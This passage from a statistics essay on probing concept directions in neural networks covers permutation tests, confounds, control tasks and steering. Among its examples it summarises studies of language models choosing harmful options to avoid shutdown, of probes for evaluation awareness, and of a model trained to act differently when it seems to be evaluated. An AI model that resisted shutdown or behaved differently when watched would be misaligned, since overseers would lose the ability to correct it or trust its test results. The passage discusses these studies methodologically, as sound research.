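| 30 and 120 | Controls | 0.8% | 2% |
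| 30 and 120 | Apologies | 13% | 9% |
| 30 and 1,200 | Controls | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 and 1,200 | Apologies | 19% | 11% |
| 75 and 75 | Either | 5% | 6% |

In the usual situation, with many varied controls and a few similar concept examples, the test therefore loses power but doesn't produce extra false alarms. False alarms are a greater risk when the concept examples are few and varied and the controls are many and similar. This could happen if a researcher collected 30 apologies from many sources and generated 1,200 controls from one template.

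Using sets of equal size solves the problem for averages and nearly solves it for AUC, but it doesn't help with every statistic. Chung and Romano simulated tests of the difference between two medians, using normal distributions with the same median and different spreads. With 401 observations in each set, the ordinary permutation test wrongly rejected equal medians 22% of the time. They also warn that a test with too many false alarms can lead researchers to infer a difference in the wrong direction.

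The direct test on the squared length of the difference of means is especially sensitive to a difference in variance. Suppose the 4,096 numbers are again independent, the two true averages are identical, and the variance of each number is 1.2 for apologies and 1 for controls. The squared length is then about 198, while the shuffled values average about 177 with a standard deviation of about 4, so the test rejects almost every time. The distributions do differ, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the average activation shifts when somebody apologises.

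If the variances are reversed, the test becomes so strict that it would miss a real shift with a squared length of 15, which was clearly detectable with equal variances. Most of the error comes from noise in the two averages. For the real result and for each shuffled one, the researcher can estimate this noise by dividing each set's total variance by its size and adding the two values, then subtract the estimate from that result. In the first example, this correction lowers the rejection rate to about 7%. Using sets of equal size also removes this part of the error.

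### The studentised permutation test

Statisticians disagree about how to state the null hypothesis of the Mann-Whitney test. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives the traditional version, that the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the test instead checks whether the AUC is 0.5, and derives the large-sample distribution of the statistic under that hypothesis. Shuffling the labels guarantees the false positive rate only if the distributions are equal. When they differ, the probability of rejection approaches 1 with more data only if the AUC is not 0.5.

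Studentising, which means dividing a statistic by an estimate of its own standard error, reconciles the two. For each apology, compute the share of controls that it outscores, and let $S_1^2$ be the sample variance of these shares. For each control, compute the share of apologies that outscore it, and let $S_0^2$ be the variance of those. Ties count as half. The statistic is

$$T = \frac{\text{AUC} - \tfrac12}{\sqrt{S_1^2/n_1 + S_0^2/n_0}} .$$

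After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes the AUC and both variances, dividing each variance by the size of its own set. The usual formula then gives the p-value. If the two distributions are equal, the test is as exact as any other permutation test. If they differ but the AUC is 0.5, the test's false positive rate approaches the chosen threshold as the sets grow.

In the earlier example with eight held-out sentences, the apologies had ranks 8, 7 and 5. They outscore 100%, 100% and 80% of the controls, so $S_1^2 = 0.0133$. Two of the three apologies outscore one control, and all three outscore the other four, so $S_0^2 = 0.0222$. The standard error is 0.094 and $T$ is 4.6. Only the labelling with perfect separation does better, so the p-value is again 2/56. Both variances are zero for that labelling, which makes $T$ undefined, so the researcher has to decide beforehand to count it as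 larger than any finite value.

Neubert and Brunner proposed this test in 2007 and supported it with simulations. Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke supplied the proof in *Permutation Tests and Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC-Curve* (2014), with a journal version in 2016 titled *Permutation‐based inference for the AUC*. They show that the shuffled values of $T$ approach a standard normal distribution whatever the true AUC is, so the same shuffles also provide a confidence interval. To keep the interval between 0 and 1, they compute it for $\log(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$ and convert back. For example, with normal critical values, an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.053 has a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.79.

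How well studentising works in small samples depends on the statistic. In Chung and Romano's simulation, it lowered the rejection rate for medians from 22% to 5% with 401 observations per set. With sets of 13 and 21, it lowered the rate only from 15.2% to 14.6%, probably because a median's standard error is hard to estimate from so few observations. According to Pauly and colleagues, the AUC version kept its false positive rate close to the intended level even in very small samples. In a simulation with differences in means in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the studentised test's rejection rate stayed close to the intended one as the proportion of men in the sample varied.

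These results apply to independent scores along a fixed direction. Under cross-validation with refitting, $T$ still gives an exact test of equal distributions, because a permutation test can use any statistic. But the proof for unequal spreads doesn't cover cross-validated scores, because scores from the same fold share a fitted direction and so aren't independent. A researcher who suspects a large difference in spread should fit the direction once and apply the studentised test to new sentences.

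### Recent studies with unequal sets

Much of the work on concept directions avoids this problem by using sets of equal size. In 2024, Tětková and colleagues usually used 200 concept examples and 200 controls. They redrew the controls ten times and found average cosine similarities between the resulting directions of 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the model and concept. They took this as evidence of robustness, but they had used the same concept examples each time. As in the TCAV example, if the direction is a difference of means, reusing the concept examples is enough to produce a similarity of about 0.5 with equal sets and 0.8 with four times as many controls as concept examples. A larger control set can therefore make a direction look stable under this check even when the activations do not distinguish concept examples from controls.

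Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise kept the sets equal, and averaged their results over 30 random sets. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each of three concepts: sentiment, political leaning and depression. Pairing makes the sets equal and allows the sign-flip test described earlier, but it works less well for a concept with no natural opposite.

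Other studies remove a natural imbalance. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked language models to produce academic references and trained probes to detect errors in each part of a reference. The model they probed, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the authors right in only 13% to 16% of about 12,000 references. The researchers balanced the two classes one to one, kept references that shared a topic on the same side of the split, weighted the classes equally in logistic regression and reported AUC. The probe for author errors reached an AUC of 0.935 at its best layer.

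Based on the reported accuracy figures, roughly 1,650 references had correct authors and 10,350 had errors, so sets of equal size would use less than a third of the data. The loss of precision hardly matters with so many references, especially since they cover only 50 topics and references on the same topic may resemble each other. Equalizing the sets would reduce precision much more if the rarer class had only 30 examples.

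The imbalance is larger still in *Survive at All Costs*, where Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) study whether language models behave harmfully to avoid being shut down. They gave models 1,000 scenarios, each with a safe choice and a risky one. When asked for a single line of thought, three small models chose the risky option in 8.2%, 6.3% and 4.1% of cases, or roughly 11 to 23 safe choices for every risky one. A classifier that always answered "safe" would be 95.9% accurate for the third model.

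Lu and colleagues used an existing method for extracting character traits from activations to derive a direction for self-preservation from data other than these unequal sets. They then measured where the responses lay along it, and risky responses had higher average scores than safe ones. The imbalance could not distort the direction, so it affects only the precision of the comparison. For the model with 4.1% risky responses, about 41 risky responses and 959 safe ones give a null standard deviation of 0.046 for the AUC. Unlimited safe responses would lower that only to 0.045.

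The experiment also suggests that changing the prompt is a better way to get more examples of a rare behaviour. When Lu and colleagues added a passage stressing the importance of completing the task, the share of risky choices by Qwen3-8B rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. With the same 1,000 scenarios, that increase would reduce the null standard deviation from 0.033 to 0.018. Both sets would have to come from the prompt with the added passage, because if the risky responses came mostly from that prompt and the safe ones from the original, a probe fitted to them could separate the sets by detecting the passage.

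## What a small p-value leaves open

Suppose the apology direction passes every check described so far. The sentences are independent, nothing leaks between folds, the researcher has corrected for the search over layers, and none of 9,999 shuffles matches the real AUC. The researcher can then reject the hypothesis that apologies and controls have the same distribution of activations. But the two sets could differ in ways unrelated to apologising, such as length, topic or style.

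A difference in sentence length alone could produce a small p-value. Suppose the apologies average 12 words and the controls 16, with roughly normal distributions and a standard deviation of 4 words in each set. A direction that tracked only length would have an AUC of $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76. For sets of 30 and 120 sentences, that is more than four null standard deviations above 0.5. Collecting more sentences in the same way would make the p-value smaller but would not provide better evidence that the direction tracks apologies.

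### Controls that differ in format

A study of "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, shows how misleading a small p-value can be. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to separate questions from three standard benchmarks from the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations. The benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters versus 113, so Devbunova sampled chat messages to match them in length, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as evaluation. Any permutation test would have given the smallest possible p-value.

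Devbunova then had another language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems that didn't mention a test. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. When the rewriting changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, the probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation, so it had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark question.

Training on all four combinations of context and format reduced the error on the rewritten requests to 7.2%, but this second probe could have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts. The ordinary requests in both formats came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, while the evaluation prompts came from the benchmarks and from a dialogue data set whose opening lines stood in for conversational tests. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation,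 although those prompts were written to test models.

Changing the controls can also change what a direction means, even when the concept examples stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues fitted directions for features of skin lesions, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, in a network that detects melanoma. With random images as controls, the classifiers for these features were only 50–65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

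With these controls, however, the directions for regular and irregular vessels, which should be opposites, had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while the "regular" direction had zero or negative similarity to every other concept. Both concept sets show blood vessels and their shared controls don't, so both directions may partly represent the presence of vessels. Random errors from the shared control images would also make the directions more alike, and a similarity of 0.11 is too small to show which explanation is right. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of controls gave medical concept vectors they could interpret.

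The apology researcher has a similar choice. If the controls are plain statements of fact, the direction might represent politeness or first-person speech instead of apology. Controls in which a speaker thanks, asks or complains make those explanations less likely.

### Testing the surface features directly

A researcher who suspects that a particular feature explains the separation can fit a probe to that feature alone, without activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* did this for five language models. For each model, the study fine-tuned an "honest" version on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell their activations apart.

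| Check | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations, best layer | 0.9997–1.000 |
| Same probe, shuffled labels | 0.495–0.500 |
| Response length only | 0.487–0.522 |
| Lexical diversity only | 0.577–0.591 |

Matching the two sets for length, in 20 bands, lowered the activation probe's AUC by at most 0.0032, so length can't explain the result. Lexical diversity could explain only a small part of it. The study shuffled the labels only ten times, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. But the gap between an AUC of 0.50 with shuffled labels and 1.00 with the real ones leaves little doubt that the activations differ.

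The more serious confound was that the activations came from different models. In the study's control comparison of two versions fine-tuned on unrelated data, a probe still distinguished them with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, even without the duplicate leak described earlier. Fine-tuning leaves detectable traces in activations whatever the training data contain, so the original probe may have been detecting which model produced an activation.

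The study reports an average cosine similarity below 0.05 between the fingerprint direction and the honesty direction, and concludes that the two signals are largely separate. This is weak evidence, because each pair of fine-tuned models may differ in its own direction, so the control pair's fingerprint need not resemble that of the honest and dishonest pair. The independent unit is the model, and with one honest and one dishonest version there are only two ways to label whole models. Ruling out the fingerprint would require several versions of each kind.

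The direction also failed on paraphrases of the original questions, with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59, although its AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 on questions from a different benchmark. A direction for dishonesty seems unlikely to work on new subjects but fail when the same questions are reworded.

### Matching and restricted shuffles

How well examples can be matched depends on how well their attributes are measured. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built networks with a known target concept to check whether explanation methods would find it. They first trained a classifier to separate images with high and low scores for a blue-white veil, a sign of melanoma. Almost every image had a veil score near zero, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil. The groups differed by 1.22 standard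 deviations in blood vessels and by 1.12, in the other direction, in pigment network.

For four other concepts, Rahman and colleagues then paired each high-scoring image with a low-scoring one that had similar scores on the remaining six concepts. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations on the target concept and by at most 0.158 on any other. But when a second model scored the same pairs, they differed by up to 0.90 on some of the other concepts. The matching had balanced the first model's estimates of those concepts without fully balancing the concepts themselves.

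Matching also discards examples, which is a problem when there are only 30 apologies. The researcher can instead keep every sentence and restrict the shuffles, as with templates. Suppose five length bands contain 30 sentences each, of which 12, 9, 5, 3 and 1 are apologies. Shuffling labels only within each band still allows about $2 \times 10^{25}$ labellings, and every fake concept set then has almost the same mix of lengths as the real one. Separation due to length therefore appears in the shuffled AUCs too, so a small p-value suggests separation beyond what length explains. The reported AUC still includes the separation due to length, and wide bands don't fully correct for differences in length.

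### Subtracting a surface probe

Braun's study of benchmark contamination fit one probe to surface features and another to activations, then compared them, and found that this method can fail in several ways. Contamination means that a model saw test questions during training, which inflates its score. If the model represents familiar questions differently, a probe might separate them from unfamiliar ones. But the two sets of questions may also differ as texts, especially if one is older than the other.

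Braun's surface probe, called a nuisance probe, used four kinds of features:

- the average of the token embeddings, before the network has processed them
- short character sequences
- simple counts, such as length and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to an unrelated language model

The excess separability at a layer is the balanced accuracy of the activation probe minus that of the nuisance probe. Braun tested this measure on simulated activations in which the two sets differed on the surface but the model had memorized neither. A test of the largest excess across layers had a false positive rate of 0.03 with 96 nuisance features, 0.53 with 400, and 0.99 with 1,200. Adding controls could therefore produce a false finding, because the extra features made the nuisance probe harder to fit. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which increased the excess.

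Braun's solution was to stop measuring the level of the excess and test how accuracy changes with depth. If the weights $w_\ell$ for the layers add up to zero, the nuisance accuracy cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}_{\text{nuis}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{BA}_\ell .$$

This contrast is positive if separation rises with depth. Unfortunately, separation due to surface features can also rise with depth. To correct for that, Braun split a set of unfamiliar questions into two groups that differed on the surface, measured the accuracy of separating them at each layer, and subtracted this placebo profile. The simulations showed how much each choice mattered:

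| Problem | False positive rate | After Braun's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over 1,200 nuisance features | 0.99 | 0.025 |
| Surface separation that grows by 50% with depth | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Bootstrap of questions with the fitted probe fixed | up to 0.087 | 0.020–0.025 |
| Placebo fitted on half as many questions | 0.217 | 0.067 |

The third correction is the permutation test with refitting, which takes little compute with ridge regression. The fourth is needed because a probe's accuracy depends on how many examples it has, so a baseline from a smaller set isn't comparable. Braun reports 40 to 60 simulated data sets per setting. With 60, the estimated rejection rate of a test whose true rate is 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.03. The problem with nuisance features is beyond doubt, but the bootstrap's excess rejection rate is less certain, and the effect of a half-size placebo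 appeared in only one of two simulators.

On real models, the nuisance probe gave a useful warning about one popular benchmark, which separates older Wikipedia text from newer text. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 without access to the model under test, and Braun's protocol does not allow a verdict on such data. On training and validation passages from a large text collection, the probe was at chance (0.49 to 0.52), and all four contamination tests found no evidence of it (p-values of 0.94 or more).

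The cleanest test used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding a random subset of a benchmark's questions to the training data, 7 times for one model and 50 times for another. Because the subset was random, the included and excluded questions were exchangeable apart from the effect of training. Only one of four tests was significant ($p = 0.0075$). It was for the model trained on the questions 7 times, although memorisation should have a stronger effect in the model trained on them 50 times.

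This is the result that lost its significance once Braun counted the variation in the estimated baseline, the placebo profile. The placebo's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results, so including both sources of variation widens the null distribution by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2}$, or 1.65. For a normal distribution, $p = 0.0075$ is 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The wider distribution reduces that distance to 1.47 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745. The surface correction was still necessary, but it added more noise than the permutation test had measured.

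### Did training produce the separation?

Even with perfectly matched controls, the separation may come mostly from the input text rather than from the network's processing. For example, apologies contain words such as "sorry", and the activations of a network that merely passes its input along will reflect those words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines this possibility by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and repeating the entire probing procedure, 100 times in all. The results from the random networks then replace those from shuffled labels in the usual p-value formula. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because their analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

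The first experiment used 1,000 sentences and 10-fold cross-validation to probe BERT, an early language model, for whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probe performed well above chance at every layer. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

A random network can do this well because it still gives each word its own vector. Let $e_v$ be the random vector for word $v$ and $c_v$ the share of the sentence made up of that word. Leaving aside word positions, the average input activation and its score are

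$$x = \sum_v c_v\, e_v, \qquad w \cdot x = \sum_v c_v\,(w \cdot e_v).$$

The probe is a word-counting classifier that gives word $v$ the weight $w \cdot e_v$, the dot product of the probe's direction $w$ and the word's vector $e_v$. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so training could set the weights of up to 768 words independently, enough to cover "terrible", "wonderful" and many others. Random layers mix the word vectors without destroying all the information in them.

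For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes on 500 sentences did significantly better with BERT's middle layers than with those of the random networks, but the other layers showed no significant advantage. The advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common label.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones throughout, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

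The standard deviation behind that figure comes from testing different random networks on the same place names. It doesn't include the variation from choosing other places, which would need a bootstrap over the names. Nobody doubts that the trained weights differ from random ones, so calling this a test of a null hypothesis is strange, and the useful result is the size of the trained network's advantage.

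If a random network separates the examples as well as the trained one does, that doesn't show that the trained network lacks the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes about its own part-of-speech results that information from the input that survives random layers is still present in the activations, and later layers could use it. Researchers need the comparison with a random network if they claim that the trained network learned to represent apologies, but not if they only want a detector for apologies.

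An earlier version of the same network can be a better baseline than a random one. Before the models described above were fine-tuned to be honest or dishonest, the best probes on them already had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84, presumably because the correct and incorrect answers differ as texts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared four training stages of the Olmo 3 models. Its direction already separated test prompts from chat messages in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. Separation improved after the first stage of training on example conversations. The direction hardly changed after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages.

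### Control tasks

A control task measures how much of a probe's success comes from memorising its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed the idea for probes that label individual words, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A part-of-speech probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using anything the network has computed about the sentence.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to each distinct word, then applies that label wherever the word occurs. A second probe learns these labels, and the difference in accuracy is the selectivity:

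$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

A control task differs from an ordinary shuffle because it gives every occurrence of a word the same random label. If each occurrence of "walk" got its own random label, memorising the word wouldn't help on held-out sentences, and the control accuracy would stay near chance. If each word is treated as a group, a control task shuffles the labels of whole groups but lets members of a group appear in both training and test sets. The apology data contain 150 different sentences, so giving each one a random label is the same as the usual permutation test. A control task is useful if the sentences share templates or the researcher probes individual tokens.

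Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. They attributed control accuracy to the probe, because the network being probed can't have learned arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this interpretation. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. A network's activations can encode which word is present, which is all a control task requires, so high control accuracy doesn't necessarily come from the probe.

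*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to position in a model's written reasoning. It trains probes to predict whether an activation from that reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which is a restricted shuffle like the one for sentence length. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage, but this is unlikely to explain differences that large.

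High selectivity does not rule out most confounds. If apologies are shorter than controls, for example, a probe that measures length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, nonetheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

### Random directions

Another common baseline replaces the fitted direction with a random one. Heidari and colleagues fitted a direction to 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. They used it to score 100 chat messages and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer in each of six models, the fitted direction had an AUC above 0.7, while random directions had AUCs close to 0.5 at every layer.

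Random directions have an average AUC of 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction changes an AUC of 0.6 to 0.4. Only the spread of their AUCs is informative, and it is usually small. Suppose activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions and the best direction has an AUC of 0.95. A typical random direction captures only 1/64 of the difference between the concept and control averages, so its AUC is within about 0.01 of 0.5. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, which can widen the spread, but random directions are still an easy baseline to beat.

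Random directions are also the wrong baseline for a direction fitted to the same data, because they have had no chance to overfit. Label shuffling accounts for overfitting. Random directions suit Heidari and colleagues' design better, because they fitted their direction on other prompts. The risk there was that any fixed direction might separate two such different kinds of text. Their result makes that unlikely, but the two sets of test prompts still differed in topic, style and length. In their largest model, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the benchmark prompts looked more like ordinary use than the chat messages did.

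To compare these baselines, consider a direction that tracks only sentence length, in data where apologies are shorter:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Likely result for the length direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Do the sets differ in the activations? | Small p-value |
| Length-only probe | Could length explain the separation? | Similar AUC |
| Length-matched controls | Does anything beyond length separate the sets? | AUC near 0.5 |
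| Control task | Could the probe have memorised its inputs? | High selectivity |
| Random networks | Did training add to the separation? | Little or no advantage |
| Random directions | Would any direction have done as well? | Clearly better than random |

The length direction would pass the three comparisons that researchers can run without thinking about the control examples. A comparison with random networks rules it out only because length is easy to recover from the input, and the same comparison would also rule out a real apology detector that relied on the word "sorry".

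### From separation to use

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) with observing that probes detect what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses. Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in the same year, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

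The TCAV score also depends on the network's output, but any confounding in the concept vector also affects the score. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which every red shape was a triangle. The score suggested that redness made the network more likely to predict "striped triangles", but the "red" vector had come to resemble the "triangle" vector. The network made no errors on 2,374 test images of striped triangles, many of them in other colours, so it was probably not relying on red.

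Heidari and colleagues tested whether encoding is linked to behaviour in language models. Another language model rated each output from 0 to 3 for mentions of being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between this rating and the position along the direction never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than the correlation for random directions.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models represent something they don't express, because nearly all the outputs were rated zero, which limits the correlation. If a share $q$ of outputs gets a positive rating and the rest get zero, even a perfect predictor has a rank correlation of only about $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$. That limit is 0.41 for the model that mentioned testing most often ($q$ = 6.1%) and 0.07 for the one that mentioned it least ($q$ = 0.17%).

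Interventions gave a clearer result. Adding the direction to the activations, with the sign that should make a prompt look more like a test, raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The opposite sign had a smaller effect. However, these figures compare steered outputs with unsteered ones. The largest added vectors were as long as a typical activation, and some of them made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. Random vectors of the same length would be a much better baseline for steering than they are for separation, because they would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

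In the experiment with honest and dishonest models, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards dishonesty raised its rate of incorrect answers from 53% to 80%, but steering it equally far towards honesty raised the rate to 78%. The first increase therefore doesn't show that the steering worked as intended. Most of the steered outputs that the study inspected were meaningless repetition, which its automatic scoring couldn't handle. In the other models, the changes were small compared with the noise from using only 60 questions. Although the study's probes had separated the two sets almost perfectly, it draws no causal conclusion.

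Removing a direction can be more informative than adding one. Devbunova describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it appeared to be under evaluation and then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. The training guaranteed that there was something to find, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how often ordinary models use such a direction.

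Rahman and colleagues intervened on the input instead of the activations. They used an image generator to increase one feature of a skin lesion at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This method identified the correct concept for all 16 classifiers trained on matched pairs, while TCAV did so for 11. TCAV also passed the test on the faulty veil classifier, but only because its concept images came from the same flawed scores as the classifier's training data.

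The generator had its own confounds. Increasing pigmentation raised a separate model's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and its veil score by 7.2. Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, and some of these responded significantly to the generator's changes too. Since significance alone was not enough, they compared the sizes of the responses. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers they tested from two data sets, by about four times as much as in the shuffled classifiers after adjusting for scale. This is good evidence that the classifiers use something that changes along with pigmentation, possibly the veil.

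A failed intervention is just as hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies an input $X$, either 0 or 1, into two internal units $A$ and $B$ and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Testing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that the network uses neither, yet setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input. Language models have many such redundant paths, so a model may still use information about apologies even if removing an apology direction at one layer doesn't affect its output.
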